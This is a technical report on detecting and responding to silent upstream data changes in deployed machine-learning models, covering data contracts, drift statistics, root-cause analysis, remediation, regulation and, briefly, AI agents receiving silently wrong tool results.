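After too many false alarms, people stop reading alerts. Meta's engineers first set an alert for any feature whose share of filled-in values dropped by more than 30 percent, but the alert produced so many false alarms that they silenced it. Some spent months adjusting the thresholds, but the engineers eventually abandoned the method.

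Even excellent rules can produce too many false alarms to investigate when there are very many features. If each of 20,000 features has one rule that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days, the team gets 20 false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once a month, its alarm arrives among about 600 false ones. A model with 12 inputs and five equally good rules for each would raise a false alarm about every 17 days, and somebody could investigate every one. A large team can get closer to that rate by alerting people only about inputs whose corruption changed many decisions in a replay, and logging the rest.

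A silenced rule is dangerous because it still appears in the contract, so a new colleague or an auditor may assume that it works. Bitol's draft of a common format for check results could help. The format has six outcomes: pass, fail, warn, error, skip and unknown. Because "skip" and "unknown" are separate outcomes, a report can show that a rule did not run instead of leaving it out or counting it as a pass.

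### Rules that might have caught the recorded failures

The next table pairs the failures described earlier with rules that might have caught them. The author inferred these pairings from the published accounts because nobody tested the rules at the time.

| Failure | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | The median of each type of risk stays within a factor of ten of its past value | Alarm before the launch in 2007 |
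| SystmOne | Every diagnosis in the formula has a matching code, and test patients get their known scores | Alarm before release, if the test patients had the affected diagnoses |
| Equifax | The reference date is today's date | Alarm on the first day |
| Cloudflare | No feature name appears twice | The system rejects the first bad file |
| Unity | None, since the fault in the data is not public | Unclear |
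| Mia in Grampian | The X-ray machine's software version is on a list of tested versions | Alarm at the first image after each update |
| Google's system in London | The machine model is on a list of models with a suitable threshold | Alarm before the trial, if newer machines were the cause |
| Sentinel-2 offset | The image's processing version is one that the program supports | Alarm at the first new image, if the supplier passes on the metadata |
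| TerraMesh | No pixel value is below 0 | Alarm while the team was assembling the collection |
| Kimi K2 on vLLM | Every prompt ends with the marker that opens the model's turn | Alarm at the first request |

The table makes prevention look easier than it was, because each rule tests exactly the assumption that failed, while the people involved also relied on hundreds of others that held. Like replay tests, rules work best when they target effects instead of causes. For example, the rule against duplicate names would also catch a repeated upload or a faulty join.

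Few of these rules come ready-made. Most tools include range and duplicate checks, which cover the TerraMesh and Cloudflare cases. The other rules mostly concern versions, dates, units or the translation of codes. A team using the Open Data Contract Standard would have to write most of these itself as quality rules, often using information that suppliers don't send by default.

The Cloudflare outage also shows that a system needs a safe way to respond when a check fails. The limit of 200 features caught the bad file, but the new proxy crashed in response. A rule that rejected the new file and kept the previous one would probably have prevented the outage.

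### Suppliers who don't know or don't care

A data contract binds a supplier only if the supplier knows about it and has a reason to keep it. *Data Contract Specification*, the description of an older format, presents contracts primarily as a communication tool that suppliers and users often write together in workshops. That works between two teams in one company. But a start-up that maps farm fields is unlikely to get the European Space Agency to join a workshop, and a manufacturer of X-ray machines may not know which AI systems use its images. Even inside a company, an engineer who adjusts database permissions has no reason to look up a contract about bot scores.

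This objection is sound for the clauses that only the supplier can fulfil: advance notice, a responsible owner and, in many cases, a version number. It is much weaker for the others, because a hospital can test types, ranges, duplicates and medians where the data enter its own systems, whether or not the laboratory agrees. This one-sided contract gives no warning before a change, but it can still stop a bad batch before the model uses it.

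Users can sometimes give the supplier a reason to cooperate. A hospital buying an analyser can make 30 days' notice and a set of double measurements a condition of the purchase. Within a company, the model team can add its validation rules to the tests that the supplier's software must pass before release, so that a harmful change first causes problems for the people making it. According to *Open Data Contract Standard*, the Data Contract CLI can also list the differences between two versions of a contract. A program could send that list to every registered user, but the list would be empty if the supplier changed the data without updating the contract file.

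A supplier's goodwill is not enough either. ESA announced its offset early, but the announcement did not reach users' programs, and some users noticed the change only when their results looked odd. A program that rejects any processing version that has not been approved would have stopped with an error message on 25 January 2022. It would also stop at every harmless update until somebody approved the new version. A team may reasonably accept that nuisance for its most dangerous inputs and refuse it for the rest.

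## Testing for shifts that pass every rule

Range and median rules would miss the analyser update that turns a creatinine value of 1.2 into 1.1, but a drift test can still reveal it by comparing several hundred new results with several hundred old ones. A drift test statistically compares recent inputs or outputs with a reference sample. Nobody has to state in advance which values are acceptable, but the test shows only that the two samples differ, not why they differ or whether the difference is harmful.

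### The population stability index

Lenders often use the population stability index to check whether today's applicants resemble the people whose records went into a credit model. They divide a feature's values into groups, then compare each group's share in the reference sample, q, with its recent share, P:

index = Σ (P − q) · ln(P / q), summed over all groups

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

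Suppose a model sorts patients into low, medium and high risk. Their shares used to be 50, 30 and 20 percent and are now 40, 30 and 30 percent:

(0.4 − 0.5) · ln(0.4 / 0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) · ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063

The index stays below 0.1, although the high-risk group has grown by half. If nurses visit every high-risk patient, they now have 50 percent more visits to make.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, discuss several alternatives. One is an effect size, which divides each group's change by √(q(1 − q)) and averages the results, giving each group the weight q. Another is the largest relative change in any group. The table applies all three to the risk groups and to a tiny change in the share of men and women.

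| Measure | 50, 30, 20% becomes 40, 30, 30% | 50, 50% becomes 50.5, 49.5% | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0.063 | 0.0001 | 0.1 or 0.25 |
| Effect size | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Largest relative change | 0.5 | 0.01 | Chosen by the user |

The effect size would raise an alarm for the risk groups but not for the tiny change, which is probably what a hospital wants. The largest relative change lets a team set a strict limit for an important model and a loose one for the rest, but it is too sensitive when a feature has many small groups.

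The index also depends on the number of records. Even when nothing has changed, chance gives it an average value of roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of recent records. With ten groups and 50 records, that is 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches at random from a single dataset, so every alarm was false. With an alarm level of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records per batch, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than 2 days with 200.

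In real data, the index can cross the customary levels quickly. *CredWise* (2026) compared loans from 2017 and 2018 with those from 2007 to 2016. For the share of available credit that borrowers were using, the index rose from 0.097 in 2017 (no substantial change) to 0.331 in 2018 (a substantial change). The paper adds that these figures alone do not show that the model got worse, or why the values changed.

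### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no groups. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of records at or below x. The test finds the value at which the old and new shares differ most:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

At the 5 percent level, the test raises an alarm in about one comparison in 20 when nothing has changed. With n old and m new records, and both numbers large, it does so when

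D > 1.36 · √((n + m) / (n · m))

| Records on each side | Smallest gap that raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 |

With a million records on each side, the test therefore flags a gap of 0.002, for example when the share of patients aged 60 or younger goes from 50.0 to 50.2 percent. A change that small seldom matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues suspect that this is why the test is rarely used by banks, which may rescore millions of customers a month.

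If creatinine values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the analyser update lowers every value by 0.1, the largest gap is about 0.10. The test would usually detect this gap with 1,000 results from before the update and 1,000 from after, but would often miss it with 200 from each period. However, a somewhat healthier group of patients could produce the same gap.

### Many features at once

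A faulty join can attach each creatinine value to the wrong patient. The column still holds the same values, so its stability index and its Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap are both zero. Only a test of several features together can detect the fault.

In an exaggerated example, half the patients are old and have high creatinine, and the other half are young and have low creatinine. The faulty join then assigns the creatinine values at random, so each of the four combinations of age and creatinine makes up a quarter of the data. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares such datasets using the similarity between pairs of records. A common measure of similarity is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between two records, which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones.

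MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If we code young and low creatinine as 0, and old and high creatinine as 1, this gives 0.568 + 0.468 − 2 × 0.468 = 0.100. Without the fault it would be zero. Real samples never give exactly zero, even without a fault, so the software mixes the old and new records, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the MMD for each split. If only 1 percent of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

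Another method is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones and test it on records it has not seen. If the two samples are alike, the classifier will be right about half the time. In the example it can be right 75 percent of the time, because young patients with high creatinine and old patients with low creatinine occur only in the new data. Engineers can also use it to list the records that look most typical of the new data and start their investigation there.

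*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an early comparison on images, found that many single-feature tests together did about as well as the MMD, and that classifiers did badly with 100 records or fewer. A joint test such as the MMD can also dilute a change in one feature. When Singh shifted only people's ages in a dataset with 14 features, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test caught up to 90 percent of the affected days, while the MMD with default settings caught almost none.

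### A fault at one hospital disappears in the total

Suppose that at every hospital supplying a model's data, 50 percent of patients have low laboratory values, 30 percent medium and 20 percent high. One hospital, with 5 percent of the patients, then makes a change in its laboratory, and its shares alone shift to 20, 30 and 50 percent. Across all patients, the shares become 48.5, 30 and 21.5 percent.

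| | That hospital alone | All hospitals together |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0.55 | 0.0015 |
| Largest gap between old and new shares | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The gap shrinks in proportion to the hospital's share of patients, but the index shrinks roughly with the square of that share. Even a drastic change at a hospital with a small share therefore barely affects the index.

*REDNET-ML* (2026), which describes a system for predicting harmful algal blooms off Oman, gives a real example. The index comparing the model's scores in 2025 with those from 2017–2024 was 1.4 to 5.2 at individual plants along the coast, but only about 0.79 for all plants together. The combined index was still high enough to trigger an alarm, but it might not have been if the scores had changed at only one plant.

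Separate monitoring has a drawback, because each site has fewer records. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, simulated this with a model that predicts whether a tumour will respond to chemotherapy. They added artificial shifts to the model's scores at four sites and compared five ways of monitoring them.

| Monitoring | Reference sample | Shifted batches caught | Alarms that were correct |
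|---|---|---|---|
| All sites together | Test data from all sites | 55% | 91% |
| Each site separately | Test data from all sites | 90% | 63% |
| Each site separately | Test data from that site | 86% | 75% |
| Each site separately | The site's first batch in use | 66% | 76% |
| Each site separately | A mix that moves gradually towards the site's own data | 82% | 71% |

Monitoring each site against its own data caught far more shifts but raised more false alarms. The exact percentages are uncertain because two sites had reference samples of only 11 and 14 patients.

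Hospitals are not always the right groups to test. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that the attribute defining the affected group may not have been recorded. Some methods therefore search for the group. In simulations for *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), such a search detected a shift confined to one subgroup much more reliably than the MMD did, but it identified the subgroup's members with only 74 and 42 percent accuracy in two set-ups. For silent upstream changes, the best groups are probably suppliers, machines and software versions, since these changes usually come from one supplier or machine at a time. In Grampian, a separate test for each X-ray machine could have revealed each software update as it happened.

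### Choosing the reference, the window and the alarm level

A team can compare new data with the data used to build the model or with data from a recent period. If an instrument's readings rise by 1 percent a month, each month looks much like the one before, yet after a year the readings are about 13 percent too high. Comparing new data with the original data would reveal this, but it may also keep setting off alarms over slow, genuine changes that the team already knows about, so it makes sense to run both comparisons. Neither reveals a fault that was already present in the reference data.

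A longer window gives the test more data, so it can detect smaller changes, but it also delays detection. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, added men to a sample of chest X-rays. With 4,000 images in each of the two samples compared, the test detected the change once the added men made up 40 percent of the sample. With 500 images in each, it missed additions larger than that. A large radiology department may take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, and many patients may receive wrong results in that time. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, chose a 14-day window for hospital records, partly because the average patient stayed just under two weeks.

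Seasonal variation can look like a fault in the data. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* lists it among the causes of shifts in medical data, along with new clinical protocols and errors. Every year, a ward that compares January with October will find more flu in January. Comparing January with the previous January avoids this, and windows of whole weeks keep the number of weekends equal. But a year-old reference may predate several legitimate changes, so it works best alongside a recent one.

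A team that tests 14 features every day at the 5 percent level can expect about 21 false alarms a month. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.36 percent for each feature. With 1,000 records on each side of the comparison, the correction raises the smallest gap that triggers an alarm from 0.061 to 0.080 for 14 features, and to 0.117 for 20,000. The correction covers only one day's tests, so a team that tests daily could still have false alarms on up to 18 days a year.

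Singh says the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the counts in the paper's detailed results are the same with and without it. The paper's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also raised at most 0.4 false alarms in 30 days, while testing a single feature at the 5 percent level should produce about 1.5. A team should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own data from periods with no known shift instead of relying on published rates.

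### Inputs, scores or outcomes

Tests on inputs can detect a change before it affects many decisions, but they need the most comparisons and detect changes that the model ignores. A test on the model's scores needs only one comparison and responds to changes in whatever the model uses, but it can miss faults that cancel out. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, one changed attribute raises applicants' estimated risk while another lowers it, so the average stays the same.

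Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they arrive late. A bank that predicts defaults over 12 months has to wait a year to check its predictions. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. Staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had moved to intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis in the outpatient clinics took two to eight weeks.

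Even a test on the model's errors can point to the wrong remedy. *What Changed?* (2026) tuned several such tests on simulated data until they raised no false alarms. One of them, ADWIN, then missed 60 percent of the changes in one kind of simulation. All the tuned tests also raised alarms when the mix of cases changed but the correct answer for each case stayed the same. An engineer who retrained the model in response to those alarms would have done so for the wrong reason.

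### Detected shifts and lost accuracy

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) built shifts that could not do harm. An image model first turns an X-ray into a long list of internal numbers, and its last layer combines these into a score for each disease. If a score is the sum of two internal numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves it unchanged. The researchers made changes of this kind that kept all 18 of the model's outputs the same. A test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and a test on five of the outputs raised none.

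They then altered real X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or brightening them, and ran them through two models. The test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the test on the outputs in 52 percent. The average change in the predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much worse those probabilities became. A measure based on the internal numbers was a better guide to a fall in the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Both models missed the study's own quality standard, but two others that met a lower standard responded to the harmless changes in the same way.

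Natural shifts can be harmless too. Kore and colleagues analysed 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Their test detected the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, while the model's average AUC stayed about the same. They see this as a reason to monitor inputs as well as accuracy, because a test on inputs can prompt a new evaluation before outcomes are available. This supports checking the model after an alarm, but not treating the alarm as evidence of harm. Averages can also hide harm. When the researchers changed the mix of patients, accuracy for individual diseases changed more than the overall figures.

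Subasri and colleagues studied a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals, using records from 143,049 patients. Their drift test, an MMD on the model's outputs, detected a shift after one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. It detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage. The switch may have barely affected the predictions, or its effect may have been too small or too local for the drift test to detect. Of the changes in this study, the switch most resembles a recalibration, so the result gives little reason to expect drift tests to catch recalibrations.

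A larger change of equipment can both trigger an alarm and worsen a model's performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* reports a clear alarm and a lower AUC for a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays when the images came from another manufacturer's machines.

Counting missing and late inputs may be more useful than testing for changes in the patient population. In Kopanitsa's four systems, a rise in missing inputs was associated with less reliable probabilities, roughly four to ten times as strongly as changes in patient demographics were. Late data also mattered in three of the systems. In one system, the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months and then to 0.71. The AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 and then to 0.78. These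 are associations in a single organisation, but missing and late values are easy to count, even before outcomes are known.

Some newer methods test for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that raises an alarm only if it finds evidence that performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes methods that train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. When Badea and colleagues tried a simple version, the second model explained only 6 to 8 percent of the variation in errors, which they attribute to their small training sample. After a silent change, the second model may also misjudge the new readings, because it too learned from the old ones.

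Checking a few of the model's answers against the correct ones avoids this problem. Rabanser and colleagues used their classifier to pick the images that looked most typical of the new data, then checked the model's answers on those. This check distinguished harmful from harmless shifts with a hundredth to a thousandth of the labels a full evaluation would require. A hospital could similarly ask a doctor to review 50 unusual cases.

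Better detection doesn't guarantee a better model if the system responds to alarms automatically. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined models that learn continuously from new data. More correct alarms went with more prediction errors in 12 of 29 set-ups, and with fewer errors in only two. An alarm should therefore lead to a diagnosis before anyone changes the model.

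Replay tests can help a team set its alarm levels according to harm. The kidney team could lower every new creatinine value in past data as the analyser update would, and count how many days pass before each test raises an alarm. In the invented figures given earlier, the recalibrated analyser caused harm equal to 8,160 false alerts over six months. A test that led to a repair within three weeks would cut that to about 950, and this reduction could justify accepting a fair number of false alarms from the test.

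## Finding the cause and choosing a response

An alarm about creatinine values could mean that the hospital's patients have become healthier or that the analyser now reads lower. Leest and colleagues explain that a change in the population may require retraining the model, while a fault in the data may require repairing the table or program that caused it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to correct failing medical models, compares correcting a model without knowing the cause to treating a patient without a diagnosis.

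Finding the cause can take days, so the team first has to decide whether the model can keep making decisions in the meantime. If a replay has shown that this kind of change is dangerous, nurses can check borderline patients by hand while engineers investigate.

### Dating the change

Patients usually change over weeks or months, but new software can change every reading from one minute to the next. Engineers therefore plot the values by day and look for a sudden step. Suppose the median creatinine on ten successive days was 0.91, 0.90, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.90, 0.83, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84. The step comes after the sixth day. When the data are noisier, a program can try every possible split into k days before and m days after, and pick the one with the highest score:

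score = (k · m / (k + m)) · (mean before − mean after)²

Here the score is 0.0141 for a split after day six, 0.0102 after day five and 0.0091 after day seven.

Engineers then look for upstream changes made around the time the anomaly began. The practitioners quoted in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) suspect any new code, configuration or schema that coincides with an anomaly. One recalled taking a few months to notice that a filter had removed a quarter of the team's data. Another said that colleagues track versions but don't automatically match them to shifts in the data. An easy remedy would be to mark every release on the chart that shows the data.

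A matching date is weak evidence when there are many releases. If suppliers make 40 changes a week, five or six of them fall on an average day. Some faults, such as a stalled update, also make values drift slowly rather than shift suddenly. A sudden shift can also come from a real change in the population, as when a hospital opens a new ward. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) describes an invented online shop whose model may fail because a marketing campaign has attracted different customers or because a bug has left its features out of date. The list of possible causes should therefore include events outside the software.

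### Comparing sites and software versions

Splitting the data by supplier, site and software version can narrow the list. Suppose three of five hospitals have installed the analyser update. Their median creatinine fell from 0.91 to 0.83, while the median at the other two fell from 0.90 to 0.89. The estimated effect of the update is the difference between the two changes:

(0.83 − 0.91) − (0.89 − 0.90) = −0.07

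This assumes that patients at all five hospitals would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The assumption is easier to defend if the hospitals received the update on different dates, as the machines in Grampian did, and each hospital's values dropped on the date it received the update.

Records about the pipeline can also help. Leest and colleagues suggest recording whether each row found a match in a join, and how old each table is. If the music service's recorded listening drops on the same day that its share of matched users falls from 99 to 60 percent, the join is the likely cause. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* considers lineage, a record of the sources and programs behind each value, central to finding the cause.

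Sometimes the world and the way it is recorded change at the same time. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a method that maps the causes of a change and uses Shapley values to divide the change among them. Suppose a model used to raise 100 alerts a day and now raises 180. Replays suggest that an ageing population alone would have brought the number to 120, and a recalibration alone to 150. The Shapley value of each cause is the average of its effect when it is added first and its effect when it is added second. The population accounts for (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 extra alerts, and the recalibration for (50 + 60) / 2 = 55. The method can only divide the change among causes that are on the map.

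### Sending known cases through the pipeline

The most direct test is to send in a case with a known correct result. Laboratory staff can measure a control sample with a known creatinine concentration and follow the result through the database, the query and the ratio calculation to the final score. In imaging, technicians can X-ray a phantom, a physical object of known shape and material. To test the software alone, programmers can enter a made-up patient whose score they have worked out by hand.

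If the known case gives a different result, the way the data is recorded has changed. Engineers can then find the faulty step by checking intermediate results. In an eight-step pipeline, a check after the fourth step shows which half contains the fault, and two more checks identify the step.

An unchanged result is less conclusive, because the case may not test the faulty part. A made-up patient with only one week of results would not reveal the shortened look-back. A smooth plastic phantom may look the same after an update that sharpens the texture of breast tissue. It helps to keep several known cases, including stored raw images that the team can process again with the current software.

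| Finding | More likely to have changed | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Values jump at the time of a release | The recording | A new ward opened that day |
| Only records from one software version shifted | The recording | Sites with that version have different patients |
| A known case gives a new result | The recording | The control sample has deteriorated |
| Known cases are stable, but patients' values shifted | The patients | The known cases bypass the fault |
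| Two laboratories newly disagree about the same blood | The recording | None, but either laboratory may be at fault |

Language models can speed up the search by reading release notes and suggesting causes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* cites one such system, H-LLM, which reduced false drift alarms in tests on healthcare and finance. People still need to test each suggested cause, and they can often do so within minutes using a known case.

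### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the upstream change | The change was a mistake, and the supplier can undo it quickly | Other users have already adapted to it |
| Convert values on arrival | A known formula links new values to old ones | The program converts some values twice |
| Set a threshold for each version | Scores moved but still rank cases well | Too few confirmed cases to choose the threshold |
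| Use the last good data | The true values change slowly | The old data hide a real change |
| Fall back to a simpler rule or a person | Decisions cannot wait, and an input is in doubt | The rule uses the same faulty input |
| Retrain | The change is permanent, and the outcomes are reliable | The model learns a fault that somebody later repairs |
| Switch the model off | Its decisions are worse than those staff would make without it | Staff have no other procedure ready |

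Reversing the change is usually best when nobody intended it. Reversal makes less sense when the new readings are better, and it is sometimes outside the user's control. A user of satellite images, for example, could not have made ESA withdraw its offset. In those cases, converting the values is the natural choice, provided the formula is right. If a sample that used to read 1.2 now reads 1.1, the analyser may be subtracting 0.1 or multiplying by 0.917. For a patient with severe kidney failure and a new reading of 5.5, the old reading would have been 5.6 if the analyser subtracts and 6.0 if it multiplies. To tell which formula applies, the laboratory needs to measure the same samples with the old and new versions, across the whole range. The program should choose the formula by the version number stored with each result, since two hospitals may install the update on different days.

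If no simple formula can correct for the change, as with the image enhancements in Grampian, setting a separate threshold for each software version may be enough. A model can also use old data for a short time if they are still valid, as Cloudflare's earlier feature file was. But yesterday's creatinine value is a poor substitute for a current one in a model that warns of sudden kidney failure.

People can take over from the model only if there are enough of them. Suppose the kidney model scores 10,000 patients a month, or about 333 a day, and a manual check takes five minutes. Checking everyone would take nearly 28 hours of work a day. But if only 20 patients a day have scores close enough to the threshold for the suspected error to matter, checking just those patients would take 100 minutes a day.

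A damaged model may still be better than no model. With the shortened look-back, the kidney model misses 160 cases a month. If nurses without any alerts would miss 300, the hospital should keep the model running with extra checks until engineers repair it.

### Why retraining can cause a second failure

Teams are tempted to retrain because it often makes the symptoms disappear without a diagnosis. Suppose a fault makes an analyser read 20 percent too high. The decision tree described earlier should separate patients at a true creatinine of 1.5, which now reads 1.8. After retraining on the faulty values, the tree separates patients at 1.8, and the number of alerts returns to normal. If the team also replaces the reference sample for its drift test, the drift alarm stops too. The team then has no reason to check the analyser, which still reads 20 percent too high.

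Months later, a technician repairs the analyser. A patient with a true creatinine of 1.7 now gets a reading of 1.7 and goes down the low branch, as does everyone else between 1.5 and 1.8, so the hospital misses patients it should have caught. (If the fault had made the analyser read too low, the repair would cause false alerts instead.) This second failure starts on the day of a correct repair, so staff may blame the repair and undo it.

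A tree trained on a mix of old and new records may separate patients somewhere between 1.5 and 1.8, which is wrong both before and after the repair. It is safer to mark the records from the faulty period, then correct them or leave them out of training.

Retraining on faulty inputs can still be reasonable if the repair will take months. For example, a model can learn to rely less on a feature that a failed join keeps setting to zero. The team should then treat the new model as temporary, keep the old one, and switch back as soon as the data is repaired. Tying each model to a version number of the input data lets software switch models automatically.

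### Releasing changes in stages

Engineers can limit the harm from an upstream change by first applying it to a small share of cases, which is called a canary release. In the safety-filter example, the downward shift cut the share of blocked messages from 5 to 1.6 percent. If the supplier first applies this change to 10,000 messages, the filter should block about 160 instead of 500. A gap this large would almost never occur by chance, and the trial lets through only one or two additional harmful messages. A trial with 100 messages would be too small, because the expected number blocked would fall only from five to between one and two.

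The trial group has to include the cases that might go wrong, because a test at one hospital cannot reveal a fault that affects only another hospital's analysers.

Running the old and new inputs side by side avoids exposing anyone to the new version. The pipeline computes both versions for the same patients and uses only the old one for decisions. Since the patients are identical, a change in the population can't explain any difference. If the new version changes a share p of decisions, the chance of seeing no changed decision among n cases is

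(1 − p)ⁿ

With 200 double measurements, the chance of seeing no changed decisions is 0.2 percent if the update changes 3 percent of decisions, but 37 percent if it changes 0.5 percent. Adding more patients with scores near the threshold makes the test more sensitive, because most changed decisions will be there.

Both methods require access to the new version before everyone has switched to it. A contract can require the supplier to provide this early access. If the supplier replaces the old version everywhere at once, users can only test sample files or hold back the new data before it enters their own systems.

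### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer can avoid repeated applications by having the FDA authorise a plan for specific future changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives nonbinding advice on such plans for AI. In the December 2024 version, the FDA listed new versions of an imaging system among the input changes a plan may cover. It also asked manufacturers what would trigger retraining and whether they could return to an earlier version of the model. A maker of mammography AI could therefore include X-ray software updates in its plan.

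In separate draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends monitoring for input shifts and corrupted data, and telling users about the results and any remedies. Its examples of corruption are missing values, duplicate records and wrong data types, which simple checks can catch. A recalibration would count as an input shift. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made finalising this guidance a priority for fiscal year 2027. Manufacturers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

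The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them throughout their use. If a system no longer complies, its provider will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform the organisations using it. Those organisations will also have to monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties don't apply yet because they were postponed by an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

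The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that US banks monitor models continuously, and it extends its principles to data bought from vendors. If a model deteriorates, a bank may adjust the model's output, adjust the model itself or redevelop it. The guidance is attached to a letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance with two other regulators, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

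### Correcting past decisions

Repairing a model does not help people already affected by its errors. SR 26-2 does not mention redoing past decisions, and the AI Act's rules on corrective action concern the system itself. The FDA's 2024 text includes only a question about whether a manufacturer will rerun past patients' data on an updated model and tell those patients about clinically meaningful differences.

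Other laws can create a duty. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected, and the organisation must normally pass the correction on to anyone who received the data. In the US, the Equifax settlement arose from the law on the accuracy of credit information, and the SEC penalised AXA Rosenberg after managers hid a known error from clients. Even where no law requires disclosure, an organisation has a strong moral reason to tell the people affected, because they usually can't discover the error themselves.

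To find these people, the organisation reruns the model on corrected inputs for the affected period and lists every decision that changes. In the kidney example, the shortened look-back removed 60 correct alerts and 100 false ones each month. After six months, the list has 960 patients, including 360 whose missing alert would have been correct. Doctors should review the most recent patients first, since treatment may still help them. Patients who were harmed deserve an explanation even if the harm can't be reversed.

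The rerun is possible only if the hospital has kept the original values, the software versions and the decisions. The rerun also needs a start date for the fault. If engineers cannot establish that date, the review should go back to the last day when a known case gave the correct result, provided that the fault would have changed that result.

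## What AI agents do with tool results that are silently wrong

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as databases, calculators and web services, and reading what they return. Silent changes can affect these results just as they affect a model's features. An agent that looks up a patient's creatinine will get 106 instead of 1.2 if the hospital's laboratory switches to micromoles. A silent tool failure is a tool result that reports success but is wrong or incomplete, or does not answer the request.

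### How an agent's input differs from a feature table

A feature table has the same columns for every patient, so a team can test for drift by comparing this week's thousand creatinine values with last week's. An agent may look up a single value for one task and need different tools, in a different order, for the next, which leaves no sample for such a test. The tools often belong to other companies, which may not know that the agent exists.

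The agent also reads each result as text. A program that expects a number will reject an error page, but a language model can read the page and continue. However, a language model that has learned some medicine might recognise 106 milligrams per decilitre as impossible, which a decision tree cannot do.

A service may also misread the requests an agent writes without returning an error. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four requests to a commercial search service, changing only the spelling and format of two filters. All four responses reported success.

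| Seniority | Number of employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | No filter | 160,884 |

The service expects "vp" and a comma. When it got a hyphen, it apparently ignored the size filter, since it returned the same count as it does with no size filter. An agent that reported this count would give a figure almost six times too high. If the supplier switched from commas to hyphens, an agent that had worked for months could suddenly start making this mistake.

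Agents can also keep themselves from noticing errors. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes runs in which Llama 4 Maverick guessed that a column was named "age" when it was named "AGE_YRS".

The agent's code checked for missing columns and, when one was missing, returned an average of 0.0 or a count of zero customers instead of stopping with an error. A supplier could cause the same result by renaming a column.

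### How one wrong category spreads

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed a single wrong value through an online shopping system. The task was to analyse a user's interests, choose between finance and pets, and suggest keywords for recommending live streams. The user had spent a long time on an article in the category "finance, stocks". The researchers changed only the category, to "pets, cats".

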